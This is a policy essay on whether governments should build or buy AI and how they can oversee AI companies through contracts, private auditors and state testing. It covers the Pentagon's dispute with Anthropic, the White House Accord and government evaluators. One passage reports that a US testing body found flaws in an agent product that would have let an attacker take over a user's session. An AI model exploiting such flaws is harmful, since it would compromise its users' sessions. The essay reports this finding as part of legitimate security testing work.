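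Britain's Incubator for AI supports a more modest case. This government team of about 60 people builds and deploys tools for public services. In *How to build an AI team in government*, Shahrukh Wani (2026) summarises a draft playbook on the team, written with four co-authors. They recommend paying specialists well, giving them a technical career path and difficult but achievable work, and removing red tape. They also recommend that such a team mix risky projects with smaller ones that win support in the meantime, and focus on processes that affect many people.

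Wani roughly estimates that an AI engineer on the team costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year, including pension and overheads, against £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days of a consultant from one of the big accounting firms. This comparison assumes a full year's work. On the same numbers, the employee is cheaper only if the government has at least about 120 to 200 days of work a year for them, depending on the rates. A team that serves many departments can easily fill that time, and what it learns on one project stays in government for the next. Wani admires the team, however, and its headline result, a tool that could cut the time for most planning decisions from eight weeks to four, is still a forecast.

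France has a similar team called ALLiaNCE. According to the OECD, it helps ministries that face the same technical problems design and test tools, so that they don't each pay to solve those problems. Such teams can write the applications without training their own model.

### The case for buying

Buying is quick because a department can connect to a commercial model over the internet with almost no hardware. The vendor also develops the next version. In *Starting an AI project*, the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, points out that the market offers some of the most advanced capabilities. It advises new government teams to rely on contractors at first, but to choose ones with a clear mandate to train public employees.

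Public bodies also have to compete for users, including their own staff. Vincent and colleagues concede that a public model risks irrelevance unless it is good, or at least competitive. In British councils, staff have turned to other tools when the official ones didn't satisfy them. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services and heard that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and putting sensitive case notes into it. A government that builds an inferior model to protect its data could end up protecting it less well than one that buys a good model on strict terms.

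To buy AI well, a government still has to be a smart buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists long-standing concerns about federal purchasing, such as monitoring performance, securing rights to data and getting enough competition, and adds a newer one, that vendors may have trained their models on flawed data. Competition is a real concern. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 per cent of the market for selling businesses access to language models. Open models help because a government that can run one has an alternative when a vendor raises its price, just as a city does if it keeps a few of its own rubbish crews.

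### Rules and procedures as the tighter constraint

Two writers at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, think this debate overlooks the main obstacle. Ann Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, argues that agencies' own structures and habits hold them back more than a lack of tools does. Her example is the federal office that handles civil servants' pensions. It could use AI to extract data from scanned retirement files, but the paper originals are stored underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. As long as people have to fetch and handle them by hand, the process will hardly speed up, whoever built the AI.

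Lewis also argues that because outside firms do most federal IT work, agencies tend to let them define the problem as well, and a vendor will naturally define it as one that its product solves. Losing this part of steering is more serious than losing the programming work.

Jennifer Pahlka (2024) comes close to Osborne and Gaebler's image when she writes that elected leaders are trying to steer but "the rudder is loose from the helm". She blames what she calls a cascade of rigidity, in which each layer of the bureaucracy interprets a sensible rule more strictly than the layer above it. Technical teams are supposed to choose from about 300 safeguards in federal security law, but she writes that officials routinely make them apply every one, which adds months or years and leaves less time for testing. Hiring works the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest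 to find security flaws, then applied for a job there. Personnel staff who didn't understand his résumé rejected him and advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years.

Both writers chose their examples, and neither measures how much delay the rules cause compared with a lack of money or skill. But the examples weaken both sides of the argument, because the hiring rules make it hard to build and the security rules delay software whoever writes it. Pahlka adds that a White House budget office memo, A-76, required agencies to outsource wherever possible, so some of them never had a free choice between building and buying. The Incubator paper seems to agree with the diagnosis, since its first lesson includes cutting red tape. It also reports that the largest barrier to spreading a tool can be the state of public data, and most of the old records in British councils are still manual.

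### What governments do now

Canada's federal AI register, released in November 2025, is one of the fullest published counts of government AI systems, listing 409 systems in 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the register in *Bureaucratic Silences*.

| Who developed the system | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| The government itself | 43.3 per cent |
| Outside vendors | 38.1 per cent |
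| Open-source developers | 6.1 per cent |

Microsoft was the largest vendor, with 46 systems. These shares count every system equally, whether it is a small in-house search tool or a national platform. They also do not show who built each layer of a system, and an application that civil servants wrote may still run on a company's model. Only 39 per cent of the systems were in production, while 44 per cent were in development. Das and colleagues also found that the register rarely describes how staff learn to use the systems or interpret their output.

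The American figures cover only spending on purchases, so they cannot show how much agencies build. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, summarises a study they published with Brookings.

| US federal AI contracts | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money the government has committed | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value of the contracts | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

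The Department of Defense held 1,319 of the 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026 and 98.9 per cent of their potential value. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* adds that only 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts, up from 17 in 2022. The suppliers with the most contract value include Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which sell software and services and are not known for training large models. Dawson and colleagues see the rise of fixed-price contracts as a sign of growing maturity, but most of the potential value is still in contracts that pay by the order or reimburse costs. They attribute this partly to continuing uncertainty about what agencies will need.

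British councils are in the weakest position. Lyu and colleagues cite a survey in which 95 per cent of councils were using or exploring generative AI, yet only 2 per cent of the local public-sector workforce has a background in digital work, data or technology, against 6 per cent across the whole public sector. Microsoft has won contracts worth over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", who don't always act promptly on requests for changes. Some councils have built tools for specific children's needs, and interviewees thought these usually fitted better than the standard products. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common that is, and few councils have the staff to build their own tools.

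To address this kind of gap, Dunleavy and Margetts propose that a well-staffed national centre develop software once and provide it to local bodies free or very cheaply, while the local bodies deal with the public. A council would then not have to build applications or bargain alone with Microsoft, but it would still have to check the results. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary was about "something completely different". If she had not read the summary, the person she was assessing might not have received the right care plan.

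## Whether governments can oversee AI companies through contracts and outside auditors

Checking an AI company is harder than checking an AI summary, which a social worker can do by reading it. Governments have three main ways to check the company. They can write conditions into their contracts for buying AI, rely on private auditors who work to public standards, or employ their own experts to test the models.

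| Method | Who steers | Who rows |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | The agency that writes the terms, as far as suppliers accept them | The supplier, and the contract staff who check its work |
| Private auditors | The public body that sets the standards | The auditors |
| State testing | Ministers or legislators, who decide what to test for and what follows from a bad result | The state's own scientists |

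The checking falls in the last column whoever does it, because Osborne counts compliance work as rowing.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, letting the model kill without a human decision). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude.

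In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The court later observed that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential.

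Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Pentagon units had 180 days to remove Claude.

The military could not remove Claude overnight. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites Washington Post reports that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through a system run by Palantir. Commanders depended on it so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration planned to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and a rival's model would presumably need the same tests.

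The Pentagon's best argument was about who steers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to technology executives. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo supported the designation, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues more mildly, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

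Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits by saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

These reasons deserve different treatment. A supplier knows whether its model works reliably, and a buyer should want to hear it. Deciding how much surveillance a democracy should permit is a matter of steering, and the Pentagon had grounds for saying that a company has no mandate to do it. But a department that wants surveillance powers also has a stake in the answer. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises Daniel Castro's view that Congress should settle such questions, rather than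 leaving them to executive pressure or private contract terms. Anthropic's refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms also fell short of a veto, since the company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts have since disagreed in rulings on designations under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law that Hegseth cited concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

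On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under a 2018 procurement security law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Every supplier's models are unpredictable, so this is a better reason for caution about AI than for excluding one company.

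On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

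### What a contract can control

The dispute shows that a big customer can steer an industry. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become rules in practice well beyond the military. OpenAI announced its own deal, based on "any lawful use", within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The General Services Administration then proposed a similar clause for civilian purchases.

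Some writers want governments to use their purchasing power more. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a purchaser can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while a system is still being designed, whereas a weapons review only determines whether a finished capability is lawful to use. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a purchaser can use this power for any aim. In this case, the Pentagon used it to remove limits on its own conduct.

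Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and thinks it badly inadequate. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek compensation later. Many of the military's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may have a right to terminate the agreement, but by then the government has already used the AI in a way the agreement forbids.

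After protests from employees and users, OpenAI announced an amendment to its contract under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. How much this protects Americans may depend on the word "intentionally." If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it returned profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody had intended to watch them.

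OpenAI relies more on its "safety stack", which includes running the model in its own cloud with automatic monitoring and security-cleared staff. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection available, because it could block a forbidden use as it happens. But Hegseth told the Pentagon in a January memo to use models free of usage-policy constraints that limit lawful military applications, and a customer with that preference can switch to another supplier.

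Tillipman is mostly concerned with companies trying to restrain a government, but governments face different problems when they use contracts to restrain companies. A clause requiring safety tests covers the models the government buys, but not those a company sells to other customers or uses only in its own laboratories. An agency also can't impose special terms if it buys AI the way any other customer does. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), federal agencies most commonly buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms.

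A smart buyer could still negotiate useful terms for its own use of AI, such as access to logs and the right to test each new version. That takes staff, and *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depleting the federal purchasing workforce while the Pentagon's AI strategy gives those staff more discretion.

A former Google DeepMind employee tried to close the enforcement gap by drafting *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, which combines red lines with audits. It would forbid autonomous targeting without human control but allow missile defence, and its audits would respect military secrecy. The author expected Google's cloud business to use any loophole to make deals and the Pentagon to want no such terms. A contract between the two is unlikely to provide for an auditor if neither wants one.

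### Private auditors and public standards

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of outside checkers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their proposal applies something close to Osborne and Gaebler's idea to regulation itself. Government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that it thinks can achieve them. AI companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government can withdraw the licence of any whose clients miss the required outcomes.

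Self-driving cars are a good case for private regulation. A government could set a maximum rate of serious injuries per million miles. One private regulator might require thousands of hours of simulated driving, while another might put its own monitoring devices in the cars. Officials could check the injury rate against the limit without having to know which method was better.

The scheme would appeal to a state that can't match the salaries or knowledge of AI companies. Its weakness is that companies will prefer a lenient regulator unless the government can detect leniency. Car injuries are common enough for the government to do this. But with a rare disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, ten years without an incident might mean that the regulator was good or just that it was lucky. The government would then have to judge the regulator's methods itself, which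 requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. The Accord also relies on outside checkers but gives government a much smaller role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

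In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on a schedule. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim for its board committee to have met. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so they could start without settled standards to audit against.

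| | Regulatory markets | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor | The company | The company |
| Who may be an auditor | Firms that the government licenses | Anyone the company picks |
| Who sets the standard | Government sets the outcomes, and private regulators work out the methods | The companies, which have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards |
| Who checks the auditor | Government, which can take away its licence | Nobody outside the company, whose board committee receives the reports |

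Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She more or less calls these three gaps a loophole. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the risk is real. Private firms hired to do checks can cut corners, as US Investigative Services did when it certified unfinished background checks as complete.

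Having companies pay their own auditors is a more serious problem in AI than in most industries because there are so few customers. If an audit firm specialises in the six signatories and offends one of them, it may lose a sixth of its market. A levy would help. Each company could pay into a common fund that a public body used to hire and assign auditors, so that no auditor depended on the company it was inspecting for its next job.

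Someone would still have to judge the auditors' work, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that government do so. Its August framework (ARI, 2026) would allow a market of government-accredited private verifiers to assist federal examiners, but government would remain the backstop and only government could impose binding consequences. This would keep most of the benefits of private auditing, but it assumes that government has examiners good enough to notice a bad audit.

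### Testing by the state's own experts

Britain and the United States both have such examiners. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. It studies what advanced models can do, tests their safeguards and researches ways to control them. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the federal standards agency and focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Congress provided far less money for its predecessor, up to $10 million in 2024.

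Neither body licenses models, and both have needed companies' consent to get access to them before release. Voluntary access can still lead companies to fix flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

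Governments also have knowledge that private auditors lack. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and that information is secret. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that the federal government has access to classified intelligence and other capabilities that no company can replicate.

Government access to AI models is a weaker point. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days with an advanced model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says the period shrank after pushback from industry, including from the investor and Trump adviser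 David Sacks.

Making the tests compulsory wouldn't be enough if CAISI lacked the capacity to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI has four teams, each evaluation takes a team six weeks, and companies release 50 models a year. The teams can finish about 34 evaluations, so the other 16 models are released untested. With six teams, CAISI could test all 50 under the same law.

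Government testers need oversight too. In September a coalition asked the White House, in a letter published by ARI, to release its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. The government can publish its rules for deciding what happens after a bad result, even though test questions about weapons have to stay secret.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

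According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". In November 2026, he proposed a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with legislation requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

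In Osborne's terms, this plan gives government more steering and more rowing to do. Government would decide when training is too dangerous, and somebody would have to work inside the laboratories to find out how dangerous it is.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company drafts the rules for his industry, because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and sit through a three-month wait more easily than a smaller rival trying to catch up. But the plan would let officials stop Anthropic's own training, which a company seeking capture would be unlikely to propose.

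By the same test the Accord looks worse, because it lets the companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors. Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". His objection is stronger against how Amodei's law might work in practice. Officials who can't judge what makes a training run risky would probably adopt whatever threshold the companies suggested, and evaluators who hoped for a job at the laboratory might judge it leniently. Both dangers are reasons to pay for independent state experts before passing the law, or at least at the same time.

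### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

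Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

A government with no cryptographers, whose tax records and passports depend on the affected algorithms, would have got little help from its contracts with AI companies, because the flaw was in the cryptography and not in anything the companies had sold it. An auditor of the kind the Accord describes might have checked whether Anthropic was keeping the discovery secure, but would probably not have known whether the mathematics was right. The government would have learned from the news that something was wrong with some of its security.

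The country could still have usefully moved its systems to the new standards without understanding the weaknesses. But it could do so only because another state had already done the rowing, since the US standards agency had spent years running a public competition to choose those algorithms. Without its own experts or a well-informed ally, the country could not have decided which systems to move first, or known whether to believe that there was no immediate threat.

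Governments needed more than expertise, however. Britain could judge the discovery, but only after the Americans had shared it. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency, which has employed mathematicians for decades, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency knew enough to make the request but apparently did no more than ask, and the companies' joint statement announced tighter access and new safeguards but no pause.
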